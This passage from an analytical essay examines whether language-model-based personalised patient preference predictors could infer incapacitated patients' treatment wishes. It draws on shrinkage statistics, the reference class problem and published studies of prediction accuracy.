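| 1 | Her own writing, such as emails and social media posts, perhaps with records of past treatment decisions and transcripts of talks with doctors | Yes, if someone with the authority to do so gives permission |
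| 2 | Her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments | No, unless she answered some before her collapse |
| 3 | Her choices in discrete choice experiments, perhaps in the form of a game on a phone | No, for the same reason |
| 4 | Answers from relatives and others close to her | Yes, but her husband and her parents disagree |
| 5 | Any of the above, added to a model that developers have already trained on survey answers or health records from the population | Yes, if such a model exists |

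In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues add a long interview with an AI system about the person's life and medical values. This interview would also have to take place in advance, so the versions with the most relevant material depend on planning that many people never do. For S, the P4 would have to rely mainly on what she wrote for other purposes.

The proposed P4 would predict which treatment the patient wants, how she would want others to make the decision (for example, how much to involve her family), and how strong and certain these preferences are.

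### Fine-tuning or a prompt

Developers could give a language model this material in two ways. The 2024 proposal uses fine-tuning. A language model's predictions depend on a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters. Fine-tuning runs the model on S's writing and adjusts some of these numbers to make the words she used more probable. The model then retains her emails only as small changes spread across many parameters, not as separate documents.

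The alternative is to put the material in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question, and leave the parameters unchanged. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that the P4's proponents cite in their favour a study of simulated people that did this with interview transcripts. She argues that the study is therefore poor evidence for fine-tuning, and that prompting will not work for a real P4 because years of messages would not fit. The first point is right, but the second is weaker because a program could search the messages first and put only the relevant ones in the prompt.

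A prompt can also include the answers from a choice experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between pairs of cancer treatments and had it predict others. The patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers. With five sample choices, GPT-4 was right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With ten it reached 64%, and further choices added little. The treatments differed in four features, so GPT-4 had to infer far more from a handful of answers than the single w in the worked example.

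### Giving medical material more weight

Earp and colleagues suggest fine-tuning for several epochs, or complete passes, on medical material such as questionnaires and health records, and for fewer on things like S's purchase history. This is meant to keep her everyday writing from outweighing the small amount of material that concerns medicine.

This is harder when a patient has left much less of one kind of text than another. Suppose S had left 2,000 words of answers about treatment and a million words of email. If the model were trained on the answers five times and the email once, the answers would still make up only about 1% of its training text. Equal exposure would take 500 passes over the answers, and by then the model would probably have learned to recite them without getting any better at applying them to a new situation.

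Marchegiani objects instead that if the developers already know which material matters, the family could read it. Her objection holds for a clear statement about life support, but not for weighting by source, because developers can give health records more weight than shopping records without having read either.

Her example of a patient called Alice is more troubling. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from a paralysed person, and she often repeated its teaching to her family. More recently she told a close friend in confidence that she was having doubts, but she kept telling her family what they expected to hear. Because all of these are private conversations, weighting by source gives them equal weight, and the older view dominates because she expressed it more often. Developers could add the date and the recipient to each message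 before training, but the model would still have to infer that a few doubts confided to a friend may count for more than many conventional remarks to her family.

### Other people inside a personal model

A P4 learns language from the writing of an enormous number of other people before it sees anything by S. Marchegiani argues that where S's own writing has nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from that earlier training. In Marchegiani's deliberately absurd example, the model has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support, so it predicts that a patient who does both would refuse it too. The P4 would then be working as a PPP that nobody had designed or checked.

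Two other critics, Starke and Jox, worry that even a fine-tuned model might reproduce the view most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control how strongly the personal material counts by choosing how much of the model to adjust and for how many epochs, and that only experiments will show how well this works. This is a fair reply, but no setting can remove the influence of other people altogether. If S once wrote that she couldn't bear to be a burden, the model has to draw on what people usually mean by that to connect the remark with tube feeding. Her husband relies on the same kind of general knowledge when he interprets what she told him.

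The 2024 paper therefore goes too far in claiming that, with enough personal material, a P4 would not need the patient to resemble other people at all. She would still need to use words to mean roughly what others mean by them. A patient who jokes about everything, or who uses religious phrases only out of habit, could mislead the model no matter how many emails she left.

Like the choice experiment, the P4 uses data from other people to interpret the individual. In a choice experiment, a statistician can calculate how much of a prediction came from the patient's own answers and how much from the sample, but there is currently no reliable way to do this for a fine-tuned language model. According to Marchegiani, existing methods for tracing an output to particular training text need too much computing power or fail when the model paraphrases.

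### Weights or coverage

The colitis experiment gives a surgeon a short list of weights for each patient. If a patient's weight for a permanent stoma looks wrong, the surgeon can check the choices that produced it and may find that the patient misunderstood a question. But the weights cover only the seven features in the experiment, so the surgeon can't use them to predict whether the same patient would want tube feeding in a vegetative state.

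A P4 could at least attempt that question, because it can draw on anything the person wrote. Earp and colleagues see this breadth as one of its main advantages over a survey-based predictor. However, its answers are hard to check. A language model's answers can sound equally confident whether or not it has good evidence, and critics note that irrelevant changes to the prompt, such as how polite it is, can change the output. Developers could ask the same question in many wordings and combine the results, which might make the prediction more stable but would not reveal where it came from. A P4 could also cite an email to support its prediction. The family could then judge the email for themselves, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

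Marchegiani's own proposal, the Patient Preference Retriever, would search the patient's records instead of predicting their preferences. It would show the family relevant statements word for word, for and against treatment, each with its date and source. The family would know exactly what they were looking at, but they would also be reading the patient's private messages.

She defends this by arguing that either the patient's records contain evidence of what the patient would want, in which case the family should read it, or they don't, in which case a P4's prediction is only a guess. This leaves out indirect evidence, as the worked example shows. None of the man's three choices concerned 10 months at a burden of 6, and someone reading them one at a time would find no statement about it, yet together they made his answer predictable. A model can usefully combine such evidence. Anyone can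 check the arithmetic in that example, but nobody can yet do the same for a fine-tuned P4.

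## When does evidence about the person beat the group average?

A survey average is steadier than a patient's own answers, because those are usually few and people answer inconsistently, but it describes other people. Statisticians have a standard way to combine the two, which also shows how much evidence about the patient is needed to outweigh the group average.

### Weighting a patient's own answers

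Suppose researchers measure how much people would mind depending on others for daily care, on a scale where the average is 5. Each person has a true value, and the variance of these values is T. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so if T is 1, people typically differ from the average by about one point. Each answer a person gives is their true value plus noise with variance S, such as the effect of a bad night or a misread question. If a patient gives n answers with independent noise, averaging them cancels some of the noise and reduces its variance to S/n.

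The combined estimate gives her own average a weight of w and the group mean the rest:

estimate = w × (her average) + (1 − w) × (group mean)

Two things can make this wrong. Noise in her answers adds w² × S/n to the expected squared error, and her real difference from the group adds (1 − w)² × T. Raising w increases the error from noise and reduces the error from treating her as average. The total is smallest when a slight change in w would raise one by as much as it lowers the other, which happens when w × S/n = (1 − w) × T. Solving for w gives:

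w = T / (T + S/n)

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimate for one person towards the group mean. The pull is stronger when the evidence about that person is scarce or noisy. The table uses T = 1, S = 4 and a hypothetical patient whose answers average 8.

| Her answers | Weight on her answers | Combined estimate | Expected squared error, group mean only | Her answers only | Combined |
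|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

If she has given only one answer, a family would do better to use the group mean alone than her answer alone. The two tie at four answers, and beyond that her own answers are better. In general, they tie at S/T answers, so the tie would take only one answer if people differed more (T = 4) and 16 if they nearly agreed (T = 0.25).

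The combined estimate is more accurate than either source alone in every row, so there is no reason to use only one source if the goal is average accuracy. But the improvement can be small. Adding one answer from the person to the group mean reduces the error only from 1 to 0.8.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried this kind of weighting on baseball. They used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 turns at bat in the 1970 season to predict how each would hit for the rest of it. They estimated T from how widely the 18 averages were spread, which gave each player's own record a weight of only 0.21. The total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own records and 5.01 for the combined estimates, on a scale that makes the noise about equal for every player. The combined estimate was closer than the player's own record for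 15 of the 18.

The amount of evidence also varies from person to person. The same paper estimates rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate also had the noisiest measurement, so its estimate shrank by 88% and the city fell from first place to twelfth. By the same logic, two patients who gave the same average answer should get different predictions if one answered sixteen questions and the other answered one.

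### Learning how much people differ

In practice nobody knows T or S in advance. If everyone answered the question about dependence once, the answers would have a variance of 5, and researchers could not tell whether people disagreed with each other or were inconsistent. Asking each person the question several times separates the two, because differences between one person's answers can only come from noise.

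A hierarchical model estimates the group's mean and spread together with each person's values. In *Bayesian Hierarchical Models for Personalized Health Care*, Banholzer and Feuerriegel compare it with two simpler methods. One, complete pooling, gives everyone the same average, as if T were zero, which would set w to 0 in the formula above. The other, no pooling, analyses each person separately, as if T were infinite, which would set w to 1.

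The mixed logit model in the colitis experiment works this way, using choices instead of numerical answers. Because a choice shows only which option a person preferred, w has no simple formula, but the model still pulls each patient's weights towards the group's.

Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, tested such a model on simulated customers whose true weights they knew, which had a variance of 1 across the population. With no choices from a customer, the model's estimate of each weight was off by 0.8 on average. The average error fell to about 0.72 with one choice, 0.45 with ten and 0.35 with twenty, and was still 0.25 with fifty. Most of the improvement came from the first ten choices.

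They then applied the method to real people choosing between four hypothetical electricity suppliers, and predicted each person's last choice from their earlier ones. On average, the model gave the supplier the person actually chose a probability of 0.35 from group data alone and 0.50 with the earlier choices added. The prediction improved for 260 of the 361 people but got worse for the other 101. One possible reason is that the researchers had left out features that did not matter to the sample as a whole but may have mattered a great deal to some individuals. A medical questionnaire could fail an unusual patient in the same way, by omitting the consideration she cares about most.

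### Evidence from the rest of life

All the answers discussed so far have been about the right subject. S left no such answers, so a P4 for her would have to use other evidence. Earp and colleagues list purchasing and browsing histories among the possible sources, and want to use as much personal information as developers can safely and ethically gather.

Suppose that S's purchases give noisy readings of how much she minds depending on others in everyday life, perhaps because she pays for help or insists on doing things herself. Her attitude to depending on nurses may be different. Call the difference her personal gap. It stays the same however much she buys, and across people it averages zero, has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to their medical values. More purchases will average out the noise but not the gap, so the best weight becomes:

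w = T / (T + 1 + S/n)

With T at 1 and S at 4, this gives a weight of 0.17 for one purchase, 0.33 for four and 0.44 for sixteen. However many purchases are recorded, the weight never exceeds 0.5 and the expected squared error never falls below 0.5. Four direct answers about medical care also bring the error down to 0.5, so on these numbers no amount of shopping data is more informative than those four answers.

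A model that did not account for the gap, and gave purchases the weight that medical answers deserve, would do worse. Its expected squared error would be 0.75 with four purchases, 0.84 with sixteen and almost exactly 1 with a thousand, which is no better than using the group mean and ignoring S. Adding purchases would increase the error because the model would rely more and more on an estimate of her attitude to the wrong thing.

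The ceiling depends on the size of the gap. With a gap variance of 0.25, the weight could rise to 0.8. Emails about a dying grandparent presumably have a smaller gap than grocery orders. Giving health records more passes in fine-tuning, as Earp and colleagues suggest, is a rough way to allow for such differences. But developers can't work out the typical gap from S's purchases. To decide how far to trust evidence from S herself, they would need data about other people whose purchases and medical values are both known.

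### Who pays for shrinkage

The expected errors in the table are averages over everybody, and the error varies greatly from person to person. For example, a woman might have a true value of 8, three points above the group mean, and have given four answers. The combined estimate gives the group mean half the weight, so on average it misses her true value by 1.5 points. Squaring that gives 2.25, and noise adds 0.25, for an expected squared error of 2.5. The expected squared error would be 1 using her answers alone and 9 using the group mean alone.

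The same rule reduces the error from 1 to 0.25 for someone whose true value is exactly 5. It lowers the average error by making estimates better for the many people near the mean and worse for the few who are far from it. With four answers, shrinkage makes estimates worse for people more than about 1.7 points from the mean. If true values follow a bell curve, that is about 8% of people.

How much this matters depends on the value at which the decision changes. Suppose a treatment would leave the woman dependent on others, and people whose true value is above 7 would refuse it. The average of her four answers would be above 7, and so lead to the right decision, 84% of the time, compared with only 16% for the combined estimate. If the decision changed at 5 instead, the two methods would always agree, because pulling an estimate towards 5 can't move it past 5.

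Many people whose answers look unusual don't have unusual values, so the predictor can't reliably tell from her answers that it should stop shrinking its estimate towards the group average. Among people whose four answers average 8, the true values average only 6.5, and just 24% are above 7. Noise has pushed most of the others' answers upwards. An estimate of 6.5 therefore leads to the right decision for most people who gave the same answers as she did, but to the wrong one for her.

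The baseball players include examples of both. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter. He hit .400 at first and .346 afterwards, so his early record was slightly closer than the combined estimate of .290. Munson looked like one of the weakest hitters, at .178, but then hit .316. The combined estimate for him, .244, was still far off but much closer than his early record.

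One compromise is to limit how far the estimate can move from the person's own evidence. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, warn that methods which do well overall can fail badly for some individuals or subpopulations. They discuss a rule Efron and Morris proposed in 1971, which shrinks the estimate as usual but by no more than a fixed distance. If that distance is one point, the woman whose four answers average 8 gets an estimate of 7 instead of 6.5.

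In the example, the limit raises the expected squared error across the whole group only from 0.50 to about 0.53. For people whose true value is 8, it cuts the error from 2.5 to about 1.8, and nobody's error can exceed 2, however unusual they are. That seems worthwhile, though how much average accuracy to give up for atypical patients is partly a moral question. A limit can also make some estimates worse. When Efron and Morris applied one to the baseball players, Clemente's estimate improved to .351, but Munson's got worse because his early record was misleading.

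### Which group?

All these calculations assume a single group average to shrink towards. But S is a woman, a 26-year-old and a wife, and she may also have a religion and a profession. Each of these groups may have a different average.

Suppose a patient once gave an answer of 8, and the average answer is 5 in the general population and 7 among members of her church. If her answer gets a weight of 0.2, the estimate is 5.6 using the population average and 7.2 using the church average. If she had given sixteen answers averaging 8, their weight would be 0.8 and the estimates would be 7.4 and 7.8. The choice of group therefore matters most when there is little evidence about the patient, which is also when her family most needs a predictor.

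Using the average of a narrower group, such as S's church, can help a lot, but there are fewer people to survey. If true values have a variance of 0.5 within the church, compared with 1 in the general population, four answers from S combined with the church average are as informative as eight combined with the general average. But if only ten church members had answered the question, once each, their average would itself be uncertain, with a variance of 0.45. Adding this to the 0.5 gives 0.95, so almost all the advantage over the general population would disappear.

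Choosing which group to compare a person with is what philosophers call the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a life insurer estimating the chance that a woman called Alice will die within a year. If the comparison group can include only people identical to Alice, it is empty. The insurer has to include people who differ from her in some way, and each way of doing so may give a different probability. Roth and Tolbert argue that training a machine learning model does not remove the problem, because the model in effect finds such groups automatically.

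Treating a probability about S as a degree of belief rather than a frequency in some group does not help either. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of the reference class problem also arise on that interpretation.

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about predictions for many people at once. Suppose two models match every survey average anyone has checked but often disagree about individuals. Researchers can group the people the models disagree about and find out what they want. At least one model will be wrong about them on average, and the researchers can correct it. By repeating this, developers who test predictors on thousands of volunteers can avoid ending up with two equally well-supported models that differ widely about a large share of patients. But the method needs a large group of people to check, so it can't settle a disagreement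 about S alone.

The best estimate of a patient's value depends on how values are distributed in the group, as well as on their average. In one of Koenker and Gu's examples, true values fall at just two points, equally far from the mean. On the dependence scale, this could mean that half of people are at 3 and half are at 7, with a mean of 5. If a patient's reading is 6 and its noise has a variance of 1, the usual formula gives an estimate of 5.8. The best estimate is 6.9, because a reading of 6 almost certainly comes from someone whose true value is 7. Many hierarchical models assume that true values follow a bell curve, including the one in *Patient and physician treatment preferences in relapsed/refractory follicular lymphoma*. On a question that splits people into two camps, such a model could pull estimates towards a middle position that hardly anyone holds.

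### Does a P4 need the patient to resemble other people?

The formula partly supports the claim by Earp and colleagues that a P4 with enough personal material would not need the patient to resemble others. As a patient gives more answers about medical care, the weight on those answers approaches 100%. With a T of 1 and an S of 4, it reaches 95% at 76 answers. If a patient has answered that many relevant questions, other people's preferences hardly affect the prediction.

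For someone like S, the claim is much weaker. If all her evidence comes from other parts of her life and the gap is as large as in the shopping example, the group average gets at least half the weight no matter how much she wrote. If her true value is three points from the mean, the expected squared error can't fall below 2.5. Developers could ignore the group and use only her purchases. With enough purchases, that would reduce the expected squared error to 1. But they would be assuming that her everyday attitudes are close to her medical ones, and they could only support that assumption by studying other people.

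A patient preference predictor (PPP) works if a patient's preferences are close to those of her group. A personalized patient preference predictor (P4) that relies on indirect evidence works if the connection between what she wrote and what she would want is close to the usual one. The second condition may well be easier to satisfy, since people can hold rare views and express them in ordinary words. A woman who often wrote that she would want to be kept alive in any condition might be far from the average yet easy for a P4 to predict. But a P4 could be wrong about someone who is fiercely independent at work and quite content to be nursed, even if her treatment preferences are entirely typical. A PPP would probably predict those preferences correctly.

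This is a reason to combine the two sources, as Earp and colleagues allow in the version of the P4 that adds personal material to a model trained on population data. That version resembles a hierarchical model, but fine-tuning does not calculate T, S or the size of the gap. Developers would have to test whether the fine-tuned model gives the group too much or too little weight, and report the results for unusual patients separately.

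## What have tests of personalised prediction found?

Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model fine-tuned on a patient's everyday writing, which is the kind of model a P4 for S would have to be. Researchers have tried easier versions of the task, either giving people's survey answers to ordinary statistical models or showing general-purpose language models a few of a person's choices. Several of the scores are above the 68% average for surrogates. But a score means little unless we know how well group data alone would have done on the same questions, and that comparison is rarely available.

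### Who wants to be resuscitated?

The largest test used Swiss data. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) predicted whether 1,811 participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained three models. The simplest used demographic data, a clinical model used information that a hospital is likely to have in its electronic records, and a personalised model used richer information about individual preferences.

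Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the paper, describes some of that information. Participants had said how often they prayed, how lonely they were, and how much it mattered to them not to be a burden, not to die alone and to have physical contact.

The researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They split the participants into five groups, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been tested on. The training data therefore never included the answer about CPR that a model had to predict. The best model was right 70.6% of the time on average, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

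The 70.6% should be compared with the base rate, the share of people who wanted CPR. In *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, Vilpert, Meier and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,430 people aged 58 and over from the Swiss part of the same survey, and 58.6% of them wanted CPR. The two samples probably overlap. Predicting "yes" for everyone would therefore be right about 59% of the time, so the best model improved on that by about 12 points.

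Demographic facts can account for only some of that improvement. Vilpert and colleagues estimated how each characteristic was related to the answer, holding the others fixed. Women were 11.2 points less likely than men to want CPR. People aged 65 to 74 were 10.1 points less likely to want it than those aged 58 to 64, and people aged 75 and over were 20.4 points less likely than that youngest group. The table gives the approximate share of each group who would want CPR, calculated from these differences and the overall 58.6%.

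| Age | Men who want CPR | Women who want CPR |
|---|---|---|
| 58–64 | 76% | 64% |
| 65–74 | 65% | 54% |
| 75 and over | 55% | 44% |

A model that used only age and sex would predict refusal for women aged 75 and over and acceptance for everyone else. If those women are about 18% of the sample, predicting refusal instead of acceptance for them raises accuracy from 58.6% to only about 61%. A man of 60 and a man of 80 differ by about 20 points in the table, but the model would predict acceptance for both.

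The podcast's figures fit this estimate. Its hosts put the demographic model above 60%, the personalised model above 70% and the partners at around 58%. These figures are rough, because the hosts were recalling them in conversation and hedged some of them. If they are right, the extra data added at most about ten points over the demographic model, and possibly much less, since "above 60%" could mean 68%. The personalised model also included the clinical data, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the questions about values.

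According to the hosts, demographic facts such as age and sex were the strongest predictors. Values could still have improved the predictions, because a ranking usually compares predictors one at a time, and a dozen weak questions about values can together add more than one strong demographic fact. Some of the information also overlaps. If older people worry more about being a burden, age and that worry give a model much the same information, and the ranking may attribute most of it to age.

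A large survey from 2026 also found demographic patterns in what patients value. *Patient preferences vary widely with clues by age and sex* (epocrates, 2026), a synopsis for clinicians, concludes that the patterns are consistent enough to suggest where to start a conversation about preferences, but that people vary too much for doctors to skip that conversation.

### How personal was the personalised model?

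Earp and colleagues describe the Swiss system as a preliminary "P4-like" prototype, but it seems closer to a PPP with a longer questionnaire. Starke and colleagues trained every model, including the personalised one, on data from many people. If S had taken part and said that she dreaded being a burden, the model would have predicted her choice from what other people with similar answers wanted. A PPP built on Rid and Wendler's planned survey would work the same way.

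The study is still useful evidence about the PPP, because it suggests that predictions are more accurate when they use more information about the person than age and sex. It can't show whether a model could infer from S's own words what her dread of being a burden meant for her treatment.

The overall score also doesn't show whose preferences the model gets wrong. If 58.6% of people want CPR, a model could reach roughly 70.6% accuracy by being right about 71% of those who want it and 71% of those who don't. It could also do so by being right about 85% of those who want CPR while wrongly predicting that half of those who would refuse it want it.

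The comparison with partners may also understate how well they predict. They were right around 58% of the time, no better than assuming that everybody wants CPR, but the podcast's hosts mention that many partners answered "I don't know". If 15% did so and the researchers counted those answers as wrong, the partners who did give an answer would have been right about 68% of the time (0.58 / 0.85). That would match the average in the 2006 review and be only a few points below the best model.

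Rid and Wendler designed the PPP for cases where someone like a partner doesn't know what the patient would want. The most useful score would therefore be the model's accuracy for the people whose partners admitted to not knowing. That accuracy could be well below 70.6% if those people have unusual or unsettled wishes.

### Showing a language model someone's choices

A language model can read a patient's choices in addition to letters and emails, and choices are easier to score. Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with 50 synthetic cancer patients, who each made 48 choices between two treatments. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost to the patient. GPT-4 received a sample of 28 choices from each patient and predicted the other 20. It was right 70.5% of the time when every patient's sample covered the same questions. When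 the researchers picked the sample questions at random, the average was 69.9% and the results varied more. When they varied the number of sample choices, accuracy levelled off after ten.

GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more clearly, as the choice model would predict. The score therefore depends on how many easy questions the researchers included.

A coin toss, which would get 50% of these choices right, is too weak a comparison. Most patients want to live longer and pay less, so a predictor could get many of the choices right from what patients in general want. In their next study, Cheng and colleagues describe earlier work that reached about 70% accuracy as predicting average choices from data on people with similar preferences. If they include the cancer experiment in that description, its patients had similar preferences, and GPT-4 used the 28 choices mainly to learn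 what the group wanted.

*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a 2026 conference abstract by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, describes a study designed to include real differences between patients. The researchers began with a choice experiment about whether patients would accept a kidney for transplant, and used its mixed logit model to create 605 synthetic patients, each with their own preference weights. Each synthetic patient made six choices between two kidneys that differed in the wait for the transplant, the years of regular function and the years of low function. GPT-4 saw some of these choices and predicted another that the researchers had held back.

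| Earlier choices shown to GPT-4 | Correct predictions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 72.0–78.8% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 74.7–81.3% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 76.7–83.0% |

GPT-4's accuracy was 75.5% after seeing one of the patient's choices, and four more choices added 4.5 points. One choice between two kidneys can't reveal much about three separate weights, so most of the initial accuracy probably reflects preferences that nearly all patients share, such as wanting a kidney that works for longer. Testing GPT-4 without any of the patient's choices would settle this. Revelt and Train's electricity study included the equivalent comparison, which showed how much a customer's own record had helped.

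Synthetic patients are also simpler than real ones. Their choices come from a formula that weighs three features and adds some random variation. A real patient might also want something the formula leaves out, such as living until a daughter's wedding, or might misunderstand the question. GPT-4 therefore had to recover a pattern that was certain to exist, while a real patient's choices might not follow any such pattern.

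With synthetic data, the researchers know every patient's true weights, so they could calculate how often a predictor using those weights would be right. It would still make some mistakes because the choices vary randomly. If the better kidney were always one unit of utility ahead and k were 1, the predictor would be right 73% of the time. With a difference of two units, it would be right 88% of the time. Depending on the questions, 80% could be close to the best possible score or some way below it.

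GPT-4 also reported its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Its average confidence was 75.6 with one earlier choice and about 79 with three or five, very close to its actual accuracy. A family would need more than a matching average, because a model that reported 79 for every patient would match equally well without helping them tell a safe prediction from a doubtful one. Cheng and colleagues list calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, among the things that need further work.

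GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced it. The levelling off after ten choices may therefore be a limit of an older model. In early versions of the kidney test, GPT-4 sometimes predicted the answer to the wrong question until the researchers rewrote the prompt, which also sounds typical of an older model.

But other language models have also struggled to learn from a person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested models on predicting people's moral decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of a respondent's decisions led to little or no systematic improvement in predicting that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained separately for each respondent on the same 20 examples was right 82.4% of the time, and 76.1% in a version of the task that allowed for indecision. The examples therefore contained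 enough information to make good predictions, but the language models failed to use it.

This is a rare case of a predictor trained only on one person's choices. It comes closer than the Swiss model to what people usually mean by a personal prediction. Even so, much of the 82.4% accuracy may come from preferences that everyone shares. If nearly all respondents favoured the patient who would benefit most, a network trained on one person's 20 decisions would predict another person's quite well. Researchers could test this by using each respondent's network to predict other respondents' choices. The drop in accuracy would measure how much each network had learned about its own respondent in particular.

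The decisions were about strangers, and someone may be consistent about fairness between strangers but undecided about their own death. The result still suggests that developers could try a small model first when the evidence consists of structured choices. A language model is more useful for evidence that exists only as text.

### Patients, surrogates and experts

Studies with real patients and their own surrogates are closer to S's case. In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues reported one with 12 patient-surrogate pairs. A model trained on a patient's answers to dilemmas correctly predicted 81.7% of the patient's choices, while the surrogates predicted 55.0%. Surrogates who saw the model's output predicted 61.7%.

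These percentages match 49, 33 and 37 correct answers out of 60, or five test questions per patient, though a multiple of 60 would also fit. If the 60 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 89% for the model and 42% to 67% for the surrogates, so the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. But answers from the same patient are not independent. The model could get all five answers right for a patient who refuses every treatment, and with only 12 patients, a few such patients would noticeably change the result.

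The model scored 15 percentage points higher than a version that used only the patients' ratings of their values, which would be nine more correct answers out of 60. The dilemmas plausibly helped because a patient can rate both comfort and long life as extremely important, but a dilemma makes her give up some of one to get more of the other. If the test questions resembled the dilemmas, however, the model also had practice at the task that the surrogates did not. And since both versions used the patient's own answers, we can't tell from the 15-point gain how much either would improve on a group average.

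The surrogates made little use of the model. Seeing its output would have given them four more correct answers out of 60, and the model must have been right on at least 12 questions that the surrogates still got wrong. A hospital that left the decision to surrogates would get something like the 61.7% accuracy, however accurate the model was on its own.

*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes a language model that is used to ask people about a series of scenarios. The system tracks how their priorities, such as comfort, independence and sparing others a burden, shift from one scenario to the next. It then suggests a treatment for a new scenario and shows which values led to the suggestion.

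The project team reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but not the number of participants, so the figure could come from 13 people out of 15 or 1,300 out of 1,500. The 86.7% measures prediction if participants chose a treatment and the system then matched it without seeing their answer. If they saw the system's suggestion first, some may have gone along with a sensible argument for a treatment they would not have picked themselves. That could be a good result for a tool that helps people think, which is part of the project's aim, but a patient in a vegetative state can't read the suggestion and object to it.

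Expert approval is an even weaker test. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues simulated 50 incapacitated patients who each needed an urgent decision. They wrote five value profiles for each patient, in formats that included numerical rankings, written questionnaires and short narratives. In 44 of the 50 cases, a language model correctly identified the treatment the doctors were considering. It then recommended what to do, and three experts scored the recommendations out of five. The recommendations averaged 3.92 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values.

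The simulated patients had no wishes beyond those the researchers wrote down. The study therefore tested whether a model can read a statement of values and apply it, which is only part of predicting what someone wants. The lower score was for the part that matters most to a P4. Short free-text narratives led to the best scores, which is encouraging for the P4 because real people are more likely to leave a few paragraphs than a numerical ranking. But the researchers wrote those narratives to describe a patient's values, and S's emails are unlikely to describe hers nearly as directly.

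### What does 85% mean?

The P4's proponents cite a non-medical study of simulated people. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person, with that person's transcript in its prompt. Earp and colleagues say the model could predict a wide range of preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. Marchegiani, a critic, gives the figure as 84% and also treats it as the share of correct answers.

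Park and colleagues' 85% figure is the ratio of the model's accuracy to the consistency with which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the model would have been right 68% of the time (0.85 × 0.80), and if they repeated 60%, it would have been right 51% of the time. The 80% and 60% are the ends of the range that Kim gives for the reliability of medical preferences, not Park and colleagues' own figures.

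If a man says yes on Monday and no two weeks later, no predictor can match both answers, and it seems unfair to count the mismatch entirely against the model. That is a good reason to divide a model's accuracy by people's own consistency. But researchers don't usually report surrogates' accuracy this way, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable. With 80% consistency, the same division would also raise the surrogates' 68% to 85%. It would raise the best Swiss model from 70.6% to 88%, and the rule that predicts "yes" for everyone from 58.6% to 73%.

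Scores can also exceed 100%. If people repeat only 68% of their answers because they sometimes depart from their usual answer to a question, a predictor that always gave the usual answer would be right 80% of the time and would score 118% (80/68). A score near 100% therefore doesn't show that a model predicts a person's answers as well as possible.

Marchegiani uses the figure to argue against the P4. If a model reaches only 84% with direct access to the interview, she says, a fine-tuned model with no direct access to the text would almost certainly do worse. She may be right, but Park and colleagues did not fine-tune a model for comparison, so their study can't confirm it. Earp and colleagues infer the opposite, suggesting that success with non-medical preferences should carry over to medicine, though they say this needs further research. An interview is also much better evidence than most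 patients leave. Two weeks is a short interval for testing consistency, since the people who most need a predictor may have written their relevant messages years earlier.

### Are survey answers the right target?

Almost all of these studies count a prediction as correct if it matches what someone said about a hypothetical situation. The Swiss research shows how much the wording can matter. Vilpert and colleagues took their questions from an advance directive form published by the Swiss Medical Association. The question about CPR asked people to imagine a cardiac or respiratory arrest and say whether they wished to be resuscitated. It did not mention their health beforehand or the chance that resuscitation would succeed.

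Most respondents were in good health and may have imagined having a cardiac arrest in their current condition. Vilpert and colleagues note that people mostly refuse CPR in surveys that specify a condition such as terminal cancer or advanced dementia. A model that predicts the Swiss survey answers quite accurately could therefore be badly wrong about what a patient who already has one of those illnesses would choose.

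A second question in the same survey, closer to S's situation, describes a person who has lost mental capacity after an accident, a stroke or a heart attack and is very unlikely to regain it. Of those who answered, 92.2% would forgo measures that only prolong life. Predicting refusal for everyone would beat the best model's score on CPR by more than 20 percentage points. A personalised model could improve on that by at most about eight points, and only by identifying the few people who want treatment to continue.

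At least half of the respondents must have said both that they wanted CPR and that they would refuse life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to regain capacity. These answers are compatible, because someone may want a chance of recovery without wanting to live on if they don't recover. But doctors often have to start CPR before they know whether the patient will recover. S went through both stages. Even with a perfect prediction that she wanted resuscitation, her family would not know whether she wanted tube feeding six months later.

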